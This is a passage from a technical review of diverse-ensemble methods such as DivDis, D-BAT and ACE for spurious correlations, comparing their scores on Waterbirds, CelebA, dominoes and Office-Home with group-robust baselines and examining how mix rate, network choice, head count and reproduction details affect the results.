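| Pseudo-labeling | 67.7 ± 8.2 |
| DANN | 68.4 ± 9.2 |
| FixMatch | 71.0 ± 4.9 |
| CORAL | 77.9 ± 6.6 |
| NoisyStudent | 86.7 ± 1.7 |
| DivDis | 90.4 ± 1.8 |

DANN and CORAL train a network to represent source and target images similarly. The other three baselines train it on labels that a model assigned to the unlabeled images. DivDis beats the best of them, NoisyStudent, by 3.7 points, about twice the spread. This is some evidence that disagreement uses unlabeled images better than the alternatives. However, Lee and colleagues copied the baseline scores from an earlier benchmark paper, and the shortcut in Camelyon17 is unknown. Their chest X-ray experiment, where pseudo-labeling added almost nothing to ERM, also favors disagreement, but the gain was small and the correlation was incomplete.

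Pseudo-labeling would probably fail on Waterbirds-CC. A model that classifies by background would label a waterbird on land as a landbird, and a model trained on those labels would learn the same mistake. It is harder to predict how well methods that align source and target images would perform.

The control that would settle the matter gives every method the same unlabeled images and the same $N$ labels. On Waterbirds-CC, it would need these runs:

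1. DivDis as published.
2. A network trained on the source data and the unlabeled images with NoisyStudent or CORAL in place of the disagreement loss, followed by DFR on the $N$ labels.
3. DFR on the $N$ labels without unlabeled images, as in the existing experiment.
4. DivDis with unlabeled images that keep the complete correlation.

If the network in run 2 matched DivDis, DivDis's gain would come from the unlabeled images, and the disagreement loss would be one of several ways to use them. The gain would come from the loss itself if DivDis stayed well ahead. Run 4 checks whether DivDis gains from mismatched images and not just from more bird images. Any target labels used for tuning should count toward $N$.

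A group-robust method can be given unlabeled minority images. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) describes a Waterbirds experiment that uses the 56 waterbirds on land as unlabeled target data and the other 4,739 training images as labeled source data. The source data include 184 landbirds on water, so the correlation isn't complete, but the same design would work on Waterbirds-CC.

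### Group-robust scores in 2025 and 2026

On the ordinary Waterbirds dataset, recent papers mostly report worst-group accuracy of around 90% for Group DRO and DFR. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025, a different team from the one behind JTT) reports scores a few points lower, and *Rank2Replace* (2026) reports far lower ones.

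| Source | Group DRO, Waterbirds | Group DRO, CelebA | JTT, Waterbirds | JTT, CelebA | DFR, Waterbirds | DFR, CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* | 91.4 | 88.9 | 86.7 | 81.1 | 92.9 | 88.3 |
| *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* | 86.5 | 88.3 | 86.7 | 81.1 | – | – |
| Liu and colleagues (2025) | 87.2 | – | 86.4 | – | 89.7 | – |
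| Roder and Schweighofer | 82.2 | – | – | – | 90.7 | – |
| *Rank2Replace* | 54.0 | 56.3 | 49.9 | 28.3 | – | – |

*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) reports Group DRO scores similar to those in the top row, 90.6 on Waterbirds and 89.3 on CelebA. The best group-robust method in these papers, CPT, uses group labels and scores 93.5 on Waterbirds and 92.0 on CelebA.

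The two identical JTT entries are copied from the original JTT paper, and Lee and colleagues copied the same scores. This is common practice, and *ProME* (2026) is unusually explicit about it, describing its table as "reported rather than controlled comparisons". A copied score reflects the tuning done in the original paper. Roder and Schweighofer ran Group DRO themselves and used plain average accuracy on the validation set to decide when to stop training, which may explain why their Waterbirds score is 4 to 9 points below the others.

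Scores in *Rank2Replace* are low even for ordinary training (ERM), which gets 37.1% on Waterbirds there, against 60.0% for Sagawa and colleagues and 74.9% for Roder and Schweighofer, so the set-ups must differ. On CelebA, its JTT model is 23 points worse than ERM. DivDis's 85.6% on Waterbirds is 32 points above the Group DRO score in *Rank2Replace* but 6 points below the one in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*. The gain over ERM within one paper is a safer measure than either comparison.

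Still, on the ordinary datasets, DivDis is several points behind the best group-robust scores on Waterbirds and more than 30 points behind on CelebA. In a rerun reported in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024), the best single DivDis model scored 87.2 on Waterbirds. Someone with group labels for a few hundred balanced examples has good reason to start with DFR, which also takes little compute because it retrains only one layer.

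DFR's advantage doesn't carry over to every kind of network. On MultiNLI with the language model BERT, *UNMASK* (2026) reports worst-group accuracy of 62.1% for ERM, 62.5% for JTT, and just 37.9% for DFR when it refits only the last layer. A version of DFR that also fine-tunes the network reached 68.6%, and the best method reached 73.9%. The worst group has only 87 test examples, so each one changes the score by 1.1 points. Three methods tie at 77.01% on RoBERTa, a related model, because each averaged 67 correct answers out of 87.

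Liu and colleagues (2025) suspect that some Waterbirds scores reflect overfitting to the benchmark. They trained and tested an ERM model on images with the backgrounds removed, and its worst-group accuracy was 85.6%. Several methods, including Group DRO and DFR, beat this supposed ceiling on images with backgrounds. But Kirichenko and colleagues got 95.5% from a network trained and tested on plain grey backgrounds, so the 85.6% probably reflects the training set-up more than how hard the birds are to classify, and the evidence for overfitting is weak.

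### Recent methods on Waterbirds with complete correlation

Three recent papers report scores on Waterbirds without any minority images in training. None of them includes DivDis, D-BAT or ACE among its baselines.

| Method | Extra information | ERM in the same paper | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SupER, Liu and colleagues (2025) | A pretrained image-and-text model and the word "bird" | 46.4 | 79.7 |
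| AutoBackSwap, Roder and Schweighofer | 287 images with rough marks showing where the bird is | 33.4 | 92.2 |
| BAP, Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* | About 5,000 birds cut out of their photographs | 23.8 | 91.8 |

All three make up for the missing minority images with knowledge about which kind of feature matters. SupER uses CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, to find the parts of each picture that belong to a bird, then trains its classifier to attend to those parts. AutoBackSwap trains a small detector to separate birds from backgrounds and fills in the holes the birds leave. During training, it pastes the birds onto other backgrounds to produce the minority groups artificially.

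BAP has the same idea at an earlier stage, before the classifier sees the Waterbirds labels:

1. Cut out a bird, paste it onto 10 random backgrounds, and run the results through a frozen image encoder such as CLIP's. The average of the 10 output vectors, rescaled to length one, is the bird's anchor $a$.
2. Paste the same bird onto new backgrounds and train the encoder $f$ to map every version $\hat x$ to the anchor, by minimizing $1-\cos(f(\hat x), a)$.
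3. Freeze the encoder and fit a linear classifier on the completely correlated training images.

The often-quoted 91.9% for BAP comes from a run with a different CLIP encoder, ConvNeXt-W. BAP reaches 92.7% with SigLIP 2, a similar model. Zaazou and Thomas excluded every bird in the Waterbirds validation and test sets, so the test birds didn't leak into training. But Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds from the same collection of bird photographs, CUB, and its training, validation and test sets together use all of it. The cut-out birds must therefore be largely those in the Waterbirds training set, placed on random backgrounds. So BAP saw the missing combinations of bird and background in pictures made for the purpose, although its alignment step used no bird labels.

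Unlike DivDis, BAP needs no images from the target distribution, but it does need cut-out birds and the knowledge that the background is the shortcut. With only 50 cut-out birds, it stays within 3 points of its full score if each bird appears on enough backgrounds. Its score falls to 82.5% when the birds are cut out with rectangular boxes instead of exact outlines. Zaazou and Thomas note that BAP can't work when the shortcut is part of the object itself, as in CelebA. DivDis doesn't have this restriction, but its 82.4% on Waterbirds-CC is about 10 points lower than BAP's and AutoBackSwap's scores. The networks and training differ too much to rank the methods by that gap.

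The claim that DFR fails under complete correlation also appears most plainly in these papers. Liu and colleagues (2025) report 48.2% for DFR, and Roder and Schweighofer report 15.1%, which is worse than their ERM model. Zaazou and Thomas leave DFR out of their fully correlated tests, saying that earlier work has established the failure. A score below ERM suggests that the images used to refit the last layer contained no minority examples. Lee and colleagues used a different baseline, DFR with labeled minority examples, which these three papers don't test.

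Zaazou and Thomas ran the kind of control that is missing for DivDis. Their control network trains on the same pasted images with the same amount of computation as BAP, but it uses an ordinary classification loss on the bird labels instead of the anchors. All scores are worst-group accuracies on fully correlated Waterbirds, after fitting a linear classifier.

| Encoder | Unchanged | Control with the same images | BAP |
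|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ViT-B/16 | 24.5 ± 0.9 | 71.4 ± 6.9 | 91.8 ± 0.9 |
| CLIP, ConvNeXt-W | 31.3 ± 1.0 | 80.7 ± 5.2 | 91.9 ± 1.2 |
| SigLIP 2 | 21.9 ± 1.2 | 76.8 ± 1.2 | 92.7 ± 0.8 |

The pasted images alone account for 70% to 82% of BAP's gain of 60 to 70 points over the unchanged encoder, and the anchors add the remaining 11 to 20 points. Without the control, the whole gain would have seemed to come from the anchors. The control had bird labels for its pasted images, but the baselines for DivDis would not have labels for theirs, so the images' share of the gain could be much smaller for DivDis.

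## How scores change with the unlabeled data, the network and the number of heads

DivDis scored 82.4% on Waterbirds-CC and over 75% on dominoes when the shortcut and the core feature disagreed in half of the unlabeled data. The Waterbirds network was a ResNet-50 pretrained on labeled ImageNet photographs. Benoit and colleagues vary the unlabeled data, the network and the number of heads for DivDis and D-BAT, and Daniels and colleagues vary the mix rate for all three methods. Benoit and colleagues report spurious ratios, which this section converts to mix rates.

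### Two rules in a square

Benoit and colleagues begin with a toy problem like the one Pagliardini and colleagues used to argue against mutual information, but they vary the mix rate. The points fill a square with both coordinates between −1 and 1. The true label depends on the horizontal coordinate, and the shortcut uses the vertical one. The labeled points come from the upper-left and lower-right quadrants, where the two rules agree. The rules give opposite labels in the other two quadrants, and the mix rate is the share of unlabeled points from those quadrants.

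Benoit and colleagues assume the first classifier has learned the shortcut, then work out which straight boundary each loss selects for the second. DivDis normally trains its heads together, so for this comparison they made a sequential version, DivDis-Seq. Like D-BAT, it fixes the first classifier before training the second.

At a mix rate of 1, the true rule and the shortcut disagree on every unlabeled point. D-BAT finds the correct vertical boundary, but DivDis-Seq selects a diagonal one because its loss is lowest when the two classifiers agree on half of the unlabeled points. At a mix rate of 0.5, DivDis-Seq finds the correct boundary. D-BAT selects the shortcut with its labels swapped, which disagrees with the first classifier everywhere and misclassifies every labeled point.

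Between these two cases, the DivDis-Seq boundary turns smoothly. Its angle from the horizontal at mix rate $r$ is

$$\beta = 90^\circ - \arctan\!\left(2 - \frac{1}{r}\right)$$

This gives a boundary at 90° for a mix rate of 0.5, about 56° for 0.75 and 45° for 1. On a test set that covers the whole square evenly, the 90° boundary has 100% average and worst-group accuracy. The 56° boundary has 83% average and 67% worst-group accuracy, and the 45° boundary has 75% and 50%. Worst-group accuracy drops twice as much as average accuracy because all the errors are in the two mismatched quadrants.

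If the first classifier is completely certain, D-BAT should in theory switch to the swapped shortcut at any mix rate below 1, whatever the weight of the penalty. The penalty becomes infinite if the second classifier agrees with the first on even one unlabeled point, because the probability that they disagree there is zero. Real classifiers are never completely certain, however. When Benoit and colleagues trained linear classifiers on 500 labeled and 5,000 unlabeled points, D-BAT's boundary turned gradually from the correct one toward the swapped shortcut as the mix rate fell from 1 to 0.5.

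A small neural network gave similar results. At mix rates of 0.75 and 0.5, D-BAT's penalty conflicted with the labels and the network misclassified training points. This didn't happen with DivDis-Seq. Benoit and colleagues have no proof for ordinary DivDis, which trains both heads at the same time. In their runs, it found both rules at a mix rate of 0.5 but missed the true rule at a mix rate of 1.

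### Dominoes and faces at different mix rates

Benoit and colleagues then trained LeNet on dominoes whose digits and vehicles were completely correlated, and varied the mix rate, which is how often an unlabeled zero appeared beside a car. The test dominoes were randomly paired. D-BAT did best at a mix rate of 1, and both versions of DivDis did best at 0.5. Each method lost up to 30 points of accuracy at other mix rates. The pattern was the same when clothing replaced the vehicles.

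Every method scored worse at mix rates below 0.5, and all fell to chance at mix rates near zero, because the unlabeled data then look just like the training data.

Tuning the penalty weight didn't fix the problem. Benoit and colleagues chose the best weight for each mix rate using labeled validation dominoes, which a user with only source labels would not have, and each method's best mix rate stayed the same.

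The published comparison on randomly paired dominoes (73.3% for D-BAT and over 75% for DivDis) therefore used DivDis's best mix rate, which is far from D-BAT's best. D-BAT would probably have scored higher than DivDis at a mix rate of 1.

The effect was much smaller on CelebA, where hair color is the label and gender is the shortcut. The figures are average test accuracies in percent.

| Mix rate of the unlabeled data | D-BAT | DivDis-Seq |
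|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 84.6 ± 0.3 | 84.8 ± 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 82.8 ± 0.2 | 86.1 ± 0.1 |
| 0 | 74.6 ± 0.6 | 73.2 ± 0.4 |

Each method scores best at the mix rate the toy problem predicts, but its scores at mix rates of 0.5 and 1 differ by only 1 to 2 points. Average accuracy is also a poor measure here. About 85% of the faces in the CelebA validation set are not blond, so if the test set is similar, a classifier that never predicted "blond" would match most of these scores. Blond men are so rare that accuracy on them could change a lot while barely moving the average.

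### Why each loss has its own best mix rate

Daniels and colleagues explain the pattern using proper scoring rules, a concept from forecast evaluation. Here, a loss is proper if the correct pair of classifiers, each following a different feature without error, minimizes it. If the loss isn't proper, training can reduce it by moving away from the correct pair.

A proper loss doesn't guarantee a good result, because pairs other than the correct one may reach the same minimum. Daniels and colleagues point out that even ordinary training is proper in this sense, because the correct pair fits the source labels perfectly, but so do two copies of the shortcut classifier.

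They prove one proposition for each method, for two heads:

- **DivDis** is proper at exactly one mix rate, the one at which the two features are independent. Mutual information is never negative and is zero only for independent predictions.
- **D-BAT** is proper only at a mix rate of 1. At any lower rate the correct pair agrees on some inputs and pays the infinite penalty described above.
- **ACE** is proper whenever its assumed minimum for each kind of disagreement is no higher than the true share. The correct pair then disagrees on every input that ACE selects, and the loss is zero. If the minimum is too high, ACE has to select inputs on which the features agree.

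The mix rate at which DivDis is proper depends on how common each class is. If a share $p$ of the target examples belongs to class 0 according to the core feature, and a share $q$ according to the shortcut, it is

$$r^* = p(1-q) + (1-p)q$$

When both features are balanced, $r^*$ is 0.5. In less balanced data, it varies with the mix rate because adding or removing mismatched examples also changes the class shares. The table shows $r^*$ for the three realistic datasets.

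| Actual mix rate | Waterbirds-CC | CelebA-CC | Multi-NLI-CC-Binary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.32 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.96 | 0.88 |

Daniels and colleagues give only the 0.50 for Waterbirds-CC, and the other values in that column follow from the group shares. The original table for the other two columns is easy to misread because it prints each dataset's name beside the middle of its rows. The first two CelebA-CC rows therefore seem to belong to Waterbirds-CC, and the first two MultiNLI rows to CelebA-CC. A reader could take 0.21 as the CelebA-CC value at a mix rate of 0.10, when the right value is 0.40.

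DivDis is proper when the actual mix rate equals $r^*$, which is 0.50 for Waterbirds-CC and the two-class MultiNLI and 0.75 for CelebA-CC. "DivDis works best at 0.5" is therefore only a rule of thumb.

CelebA-CC at a mix rate of 0.10 is an example of what goes wrong elsewhere. The middle column gives the four groups' shares if the two mismatched groups keep their usual ratio. The last column gives the shares that would make hair color and gender independent while keeping the same total numbers of blond people and of men.

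| Group | Actual share | Share if independent |
|---|---|---|
| Dark-haired men | 66.6% | 51.0% |
| Blond women | 23.4% | 7.8% |
| Dark-haired women | 9.8% | 25.4% |
| Blond men | 0.2% | 15.8% |
| Features disagree | 10% | 41% |

(The published 0.40 uses a share of 69% for men, where the group shares give 67%.)

A perfect hair classifier and a perfect gender classifier would disagree on 10% of these faces, and their mutual information would be about 0.33. The loss could reach zero only if the heads disagreed on about 41% of the faces. The extra 31% would all be faces on which hair and gender imply the same label, so one head would have to be wrong on each of them. If the heads split the errors equally, each would be at most about 84% accurate. If one head made no errors, the other's accuracy would fall to 69%.

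The classification loss works against this, since matched target faces look like the labeled source faces. Real heads will therefore end up between the two solutions, and a higher weight on the mutual information term leads to more false disagreement.

With an assumed minimum disagreement rate of 0.1, ACE's loss on the same data is zero for the correct pair of heads, but only if it ranks both kinds of disagreement together. Splitting the minimum evenly between the two kinds would require 5% of the faces to be blond men, 25 times the true share.

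### ACE's sweep over six datasets

Daniels and colleagues tested these predictions on six completely correlated datasets: the toy grid of clustered points, dominoes with clothing, dominoes with vehicles, Waterbirds-CC, CelebA-CC and the two-class MultiNLI. They set the mix rate of the unlabeled data to 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0 and trained each method three times for every combination. They ran ACE with assumed minimums of 0.1 and 0.5.

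The main result is the gain over ERM in accuracy on both features, after matching heads to features with labeled test data. Pooled over the six datasets, it followed the propositions closely:

| Method | Best results | Weak results |
|---|---|---|
| DivDis | Mix rate of 0.5 | Declines in both directions |
| D-BAT | Mix rate of 1.0 | Low median at every mix rate |
| ACE, minimum 0.1 | Best method at 0.1 | Declines as the mix rate rises |
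| ACE, minimum 0.5 | Best method at 0.5 and above | Poor below 0.5 |

ACE with a minimum of 0.1 is proper at all five mix rates, but it does worse at the high ones because a low minimum constrains the heads very little. At a mix rate of 1.0, the features disagree on every unlabeled input, yet ACE pushes the heads apart on only a tenth of them. On the rest, the heads can satisfy the loss without following either feature. Being proper is useful only if the minimum is also fairly close to the true rate of disagreement, so ACE replaces an assumption built into the loss with one the user has to make. Daniels and colleagues suggest estimating the minimum from how the validation loss changes as the minimum rises.

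They attribute D-BAT's low median to datasets in which neither feature is much simpler than the other. On the toy grid, for example, an ordinary first model tends to learn a diagonal boundary that mixes both coordinates, so a second model that contradicts it cannot learn either coordinate alone.

Other choices in the experiment affect the ranking too. Daniels and colleagues tuned each method's penalty weight at the datasets' default mix rates, which are mostly near 0.5, and kept those weights for the whole sweep. This suits DivDis better than D-BAT, whose best weight probably depends on the mix rate. They also trained each of D-BAT's two models for half the epochs with half the batch size, because D-BAT needs two separate networks.

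ACE's results depend on two of its settings. With an assumed minimum of 0.5, ACE did much better at low mix rates when the minimum was raised gradually during training. ACE also did better on the balanced datasets when it selected each kind of disagreement separately, and better on the unbalanced ones when it ranked them together. The main results use the better option in each case, so a user would need to know roughly how balanced the target data are.

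The pooled measure also improves when a head learns the shortcut well, which is of little use to someone who wants only the core feature. Worst-group results on the core feature are more relevant to that person, and on those, ACE with a minimum of 0.5 was roughly the best method across the mix rates on Waterbirds-CC, CelebA-CC and the two-class MultiNLI.

Together, the two studies show that the headline DivDis scores come from favorable unlabeled data. In the Waterbirds validation set and in randomly paired dominoes, the two features are independent, which is the condition that makes the DivDis loss proper. Unlabeled data from ordinary use would often be less favorable. If the background matched the bird in 90% of new photographs, the mix rate would be 0.10 and the DivDis loss would favor heads that disagree on about 36% of them. The 82.4% score on Waterbirds-CC doesn't apply to that case,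 and the score there would likely be lower.

Someone who knows the shortcut could collect unlabeled data with a mix rate of 0.5, but could also use other methods that rely on knowing it. Benoit and colleagues suggest, but don't test, combining the DivDis and D-BAT losses according to an estimate of how often the shortcut holds.

### Architecture and pretraining

Disagreement can't identify the right rule without help from the network's own preferences. Benoit and colleagues prove this with an argument from the theory of error-correcting codes. Suppose there are four target images and their true labels are 0011. Consider these seven other ways to label them:

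0000, 0101, 0110, 1111, 1010, 1100, 1001

Any two of the seven classifiers agree on at most half of the images, so by that measure they are as diverse as DivDis could require. Each is right on at most half of the images, so none beats guessing. A flexible enough network could produce any of these labelings and still fit the training data. The same construction gives $2N-1$ diverse classifiers that are no better than guessing for $N$ target images, for values of $N$ where a suitable code exists.

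Real networks don't label images arbitrarily, so two heads can be enough in practice. Benoit and colleagues trained two networks from different starting weights on the same labeling and measured how often they agreed on new images. High agreement means that the labeling fits the inductive biases of this type of network. On Waterbirds, agreement was 0.84 for the true labels and 0.55 for random labels. Without pretraining, it was 0.89 for the classifiers found by D-BAT and 0.91 for those found by DivDis, so they were following some regular pattern, but the wrong one, since their worst-group accuracies were only 25.3% and 28.9%. With ImageNet pretraining, agreement was similar and worst-group accuracy rose to 59.1% for D-BAT and 81.3% for DivDis.

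Benoit and colleagues then compared ten combinations of network and pretraining on two datasets. On Waterbirds-CC, they measured worst-group accuracy. On Office-Home, which has 65 kinds of everyday object, they trained on product photographs and clip art, tested on ordinary photographs, and measured average accuracy. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of small patches. All the pretraining used ImageNet, and the scores are averages over three seeds.

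| Network and pretraining | Waterbirds-CC, ERM | Waterbirds-CC, D-BAT | Waterbirds-CC, DivDis | Office-Home, ERM | Office-Home, D-BAT | Office-Home, DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, none | 8.6 | 15.0 | 25.0 | 10.4 | 9.5 | 7.0 |
| ViT-B/16, none | 13.5 | 8.6 | 7.8 | 5.1 | 8.1 | 9.4 |
| ResNet-50, SwAV (no labels) | 7.0 | 22.6 | 20.4 | 20.6 | 21.3 | 23.1 |
| ResNet-50, SimCLRv2 (no labels) | 9.2 | 15.4 | 22.5 | 43.9 | 46.1 | 39.6 |
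| ResNet-50, MoCo-v2 (no labels) | 35.6 | 36.1 | 49.4 | 25.2 | 27.1 | 28.3 |
| ViT-B/16, MAE (no labels) | 11.9 | 55.5 | 38.9 | 61.2 | 61.9 | 47.9 |
| ViT-B/16, DINO (no labels) | 9.2 | 47.6 | 11.2 | 55.5 | 61.6 | 10.3 |
| ResNet-50, trained to resist small image changes | 20.9 | 49.7 | 47.1 | 53.6 | 55.5 | 51.4 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet labels | 30.1 | 67.7 | 70.5 | 58.3 | 58.2 | 55.9 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet labels | 33.1 | 57.2 | 22.7 | 75.9 | 79.2 | 70.7 |

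On Waterbirds-CC, D-BAT scores about 10 points lower with the second-best network than with the best, and DivDis scores 21 points lower. On Office-Home, the drops are 17 points for D-BAT and 15 for DivDis. Standard deviations on Waterbirds-CC are often between 2 and 10 points, so the order of the middle rows is uncertain, but the gaps at the top are large.

DivDis scores above 50% on Waterbirds-CC with only one of the ten networks, the ResNet-50 with labeled pretraining that Lee and colleagues also used. It scores 70.5% with that network, 12 points below the published 82.4%. The published score therefore comes from the method's best network as well as its best mix rate. With the ViT that had the same kind of pretraining, DivDis scores 10 points lower than ERM.

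The standard ResNet-50 scores 30.1% with ERM, which is another reason to doubt Lee and colleagues' 7.0% baseline. DivDis gains about 40 points over ERM here, and about 48 over the ordinary ensemble that Lee and colleagues trained.

On Office-Home, the choice of network matters far more than the choice of method. D-BAT scores at most 6 points above ERM with any network, and DivDis scores below ERM with seven of the ten networks. The dataset has no single known shortcut for the heads to separate, so it is a weaker test of diverse ensembles, but probably a more realistic one for someone who doesn't know the shortcut.

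Ordinary ImageNet accuracy doesn't predict which network will work best. ViT-B/16 with MAE pretraining is the most accurate of these networks on ImageNet, but it isn't the best choice for either method on either dataset. The version with DINO pretraining is the third most accurate, but it fails completely with DivDis on both datasets.

### The best network depends on the unlabeled data

A mix rate compares the core feature with a particular shortcut, and different networks can learn different shortcuts from the same images. The same unlabeled set can therefore have a mix rate of 1 for one network and 0.5 for another. Benoit and colleagues built an example of this with the ten classes of CIFAR-10.

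1. They split the ten classes into two groups of five, which gave the true labels.
2. From earlier research on which labelings networks learn easily, they took one labeling that suits a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a simple fully connected network, and another that suits ResNet-18. They refined both using the networks' own predictions.
3. They trained on about 12,000 images on which the true labels and both other labelings agree. Each network then learned the labeling that suits it.
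4. They made two unlabeled sets of about 24,000 images. In the first, the MLP's labeling is always wrong and ResNet-18's is right half the time. The second set reverses this.

D-BAT should succeed when the first model's labeling is always wrong on the unlabeled data, and the test accuracies agree.

| Unlabeled data | MLP | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| MLP's shortcut always wrong | 89.2 ± 0.8 | 56.7 ± 0.8 |
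| ResNet-18's shortcut always wrong | 55.4 ± 0.3 | 77.0 ± 0.7 |

Changing only the unlabeled data lowers the better network's accuracy to just above chance. When Benoit and colleagues moved gradually from one unlabeled set to the other, the accuracies changed steadily. The pattern was the same but weaker with a ViT in place of the MLP. The ViT scored 76.4% on the set that suited it and 68.1% on the other, while ResNet-18 scored 79.0% and 58.1%.

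The experiment is artificial, since Benoit and colleagues chose the labelings to fool particular networks. They also ran it only with D-BAT, though they expect DivDis to behave similarly. But the mechanism doesn't depend on the artificial labels, so a network search on one dataset, or with one set of unlabeled images, may have found the network whose shortcut happened to fit the loss. That could partly explain why the best network in the larger comparison changed between Waterbirds-CC and Office-Home.

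### Two heads or more

Training more heads might help when two don't find the core feature. Benoit and colleagues took the second-best network for each method and dataset and tested whether extra heads could close the gap to the best network. The scores are for the best head, chosen with full knowledge of the answer.

| Dataset, method and network | 2 heads | 3 heads | 4 heads | 5 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
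| Waterbirds-CC, D-BAT, ViT-B/16 with ImageNet labels | 57.1 | 57.1 | 57.1 | 57.1 |
| Waterbirds-CC, DivDis, ResNet-50 with MoCo-v2 | 49.4 | 51.7 | 49.6 | 48.4 |
| Office-Home, D-BAT, ViT-B/16 with MAE | 61.9 | 62.6 | 62.6 | 62.6 |
| Office-Home, DivDis, ResNet-50 with ImageNet labels | 55.9 | 54.6 | 53.6 | 53.1 |

Adding heads never raised a score by more than about 2 points, too little to close the gaps of 10 to 21 points to the best networks. With this selection method, D-BAT's score can't fall as models are added, because its earlier models stay fixed. On Waterbirds-CC, its third, fourth and fifth models scored about 45%, so none improved on the second. DivDis's score can fall because its heads share a network, and on Office-Home it was almost 3 points lower with five heads than with two.

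Benoit and colleagues also trained DivDis with up to 64 heads on Waterbirds-CC, using the standard ResNet-50, and the best head got worse as the number of heads grew. They suspect that the loss is hard to minimize with more than about 8 heads because it averages over all pairs. With 64 heads there are 2,016 pairs, so fixing one pair that agrees too much hardly changes the loss. Penalizing the worst pair instead might work better, though they didn't test this thoroughly.

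These results are consistent with those on the collages, where DivDis found more features with four heads than with two. Waterbirds-CC has only one known shortcut and one core feature, which two heads can cover. More heads help when there are more features to separate, but they don't make up for a network that learns the core feature poorly.

### Current networks

The newest networks that Benoit and colleagues compared are ViT-B/16 models, none of which had pretraining beyond ImageNet. Daniels and colleagues used ResNet-50 and the language model BERT for their sweep, and two small language models, CodeGen-350M and Pythia-1B, for the tampering test. Neither team ran the methods on a current vision or language model, and there may be no published test that does. DivDis and D-BAT both depend so heavily on the network that their older scores are a poor basis for predicting how they would score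 on current models.

Newer networks haven't removed the problem, since unchanged CLIP and SigLIP 2 encoders had low worst-group scores on fully correlated Waterbirds. The pretraining method of Zaazou and Thomas did almost equally well at 95% and 100% correlation, but it uses no disagreement loss.

Multimodal language models, which answer questions about images, also show a gap. In *SpurLens*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) gave three open models a list of seabirds and waterfowl and asked whether each Waterbirds image contained one. The models had not been trained on Waterbirds. The table gives accuracy in percent.

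| Group | Qwen | LLaVA | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 94.6 | 59.3 | 94.3 |
| Waterbird on land | 81.4 | 13.2 | 79.9 |
| Landbird on water | 64.0 | 77.4 | 39.0 |
| Landbird on land | 96.0 | 99.8 | 70.9 |

Every model scores 13 to 46 points lower on each kind of bird when the background doesn't match. Hosseini and colleagues read this as evidence that the models still rely on shortcuts, but they also warn that Waterbirds is poorly suited to such models. The pasted images look unnatural, which could cause errors, and the models weren't trained on the correlation that the benchmark was built around. But unnaturalness alone would not easily explain the drop, because the matched images are pasted together in the same way.

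The gap is much smaller on CelebA. Qwen2-VL, a seven-billion-parameter model, recognized blond hair on 96.6% of blond men, the group on which ordinary classifiers usually do worst. Its lowest score was 74.8%, for women who aren't blond, compared with 81.7% for men who aren't blond. Hosseini and colleagues found that many of its apparent mistakes were on faces whose hair color is unclear even to people.

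They also tested Qwen3.5-9B, a 2026 model, on COCO, a large collection of photographs of everyday scenes. It recognized objects 96.9% of the time when a typical accompanying object was in the picture and 86.4% of the time when it wasn't. For each kind of object, they kept only the accompanying object that made the largest difference, so the gap is closer to the worst case than to the average.

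## Reproducing a published score

On ordinary Waterbirds, Lee and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 85.6% or 81.0% for DivDis, depending on how they chose its settings. In the rerun by Daniels and colleagues, DivDis scored 67.7 ± 8.1. ACE with an assumed mix rate of 0.5 scored 70.9 ± 2.3, ERM scored 51.1 ± 10.2, and D-BAT scored 33.1 ± 23.4.

DivDis scores 13 to 18 points lower in the rerun. However, *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* also reran DivDis and reports 87.2 for the best single model, so other teams can reach the published score.

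Daniels and colleagues tested rivals of their own method, ACE, which has a patent pending. Aligned AI, where two of them work, paid for part of the research. People tend to know their own method best and tune it with the most care, though none of this shows that Daniels and colleagues treated DivDis unfairly.

### What differed between the two runs

| | Lee and colleagues | Daniels and colleagues |
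|---|---|---|
| Network | ResNet-50, though the paper doesn't name it | ResNet-50 |
| Optimizer and training length | Not stated | AdamW, 5 epochs |
| Weight of the mutual information term | 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 | 6.0 |
| Weight of the balance term | 0.1, 1, 10 or 100 | Not mentioned |
| Data for choosing the settings | Labeled target data | Source labels and unlabeled target data, on Waterbirds-CC |
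| Data for choosing the head | 16 target labels | Labeled test data |
| Number of runs | Not stated | Not stated here, three in the mix-rate sweep |

The paper omits details needed to reproduce the published run exactly. Lee and colleagues list the weights they tried on ordinary Waterbirds but not the ones they selected, and they give no batch size.

Daniels and colleagues may have left out the balance term in DivDis's loss, which could explain part of the gap. They list a single weight for DivDis and describe its loss as mutual information alone. The term made a 5-point difference on Waterbirds-CC.

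The rerun's general training set-up may explain more. It used 5 epochs with 32 labeled images per batch, which is about 750 steps on Waterbirds, and its ERM score of 51.1% is 9 points below the 60.0% that Sagawa and colleagues got. That 60.0% is the nearest thing to an ERM baseline for the published DivDis run, because Lee and colleagues built their Waterbirds code on the Group DRO code. DivDis gained 21 to 26 points over that baseline in the original paper and 17 points over ERM in the rerun. The two results are closer as gains than as raw scores, though an ERM score with a spread of 10 points is an unreliable baseline.

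### Which code is public

Lee and colleagues published their code for DivDis. According to a November 2025 copy of the README, the disagreement loss is in one file that all the experiments share, and the rest of the code builds on two older code bases, one for dominoes and one for Group DRO. The README lists no commands or settings for individual scores.

Pagliardini and colleagues also published their code for D-BAT. Most of their experiments are small enough to run in a free online notebook. Waterbirds, Camelyon17 and Office-Home are too large for that, and searching for settings and training on them took about two weeks on one graphics card per run. Benoit and colleagues released the code for their comparison of the two methods.

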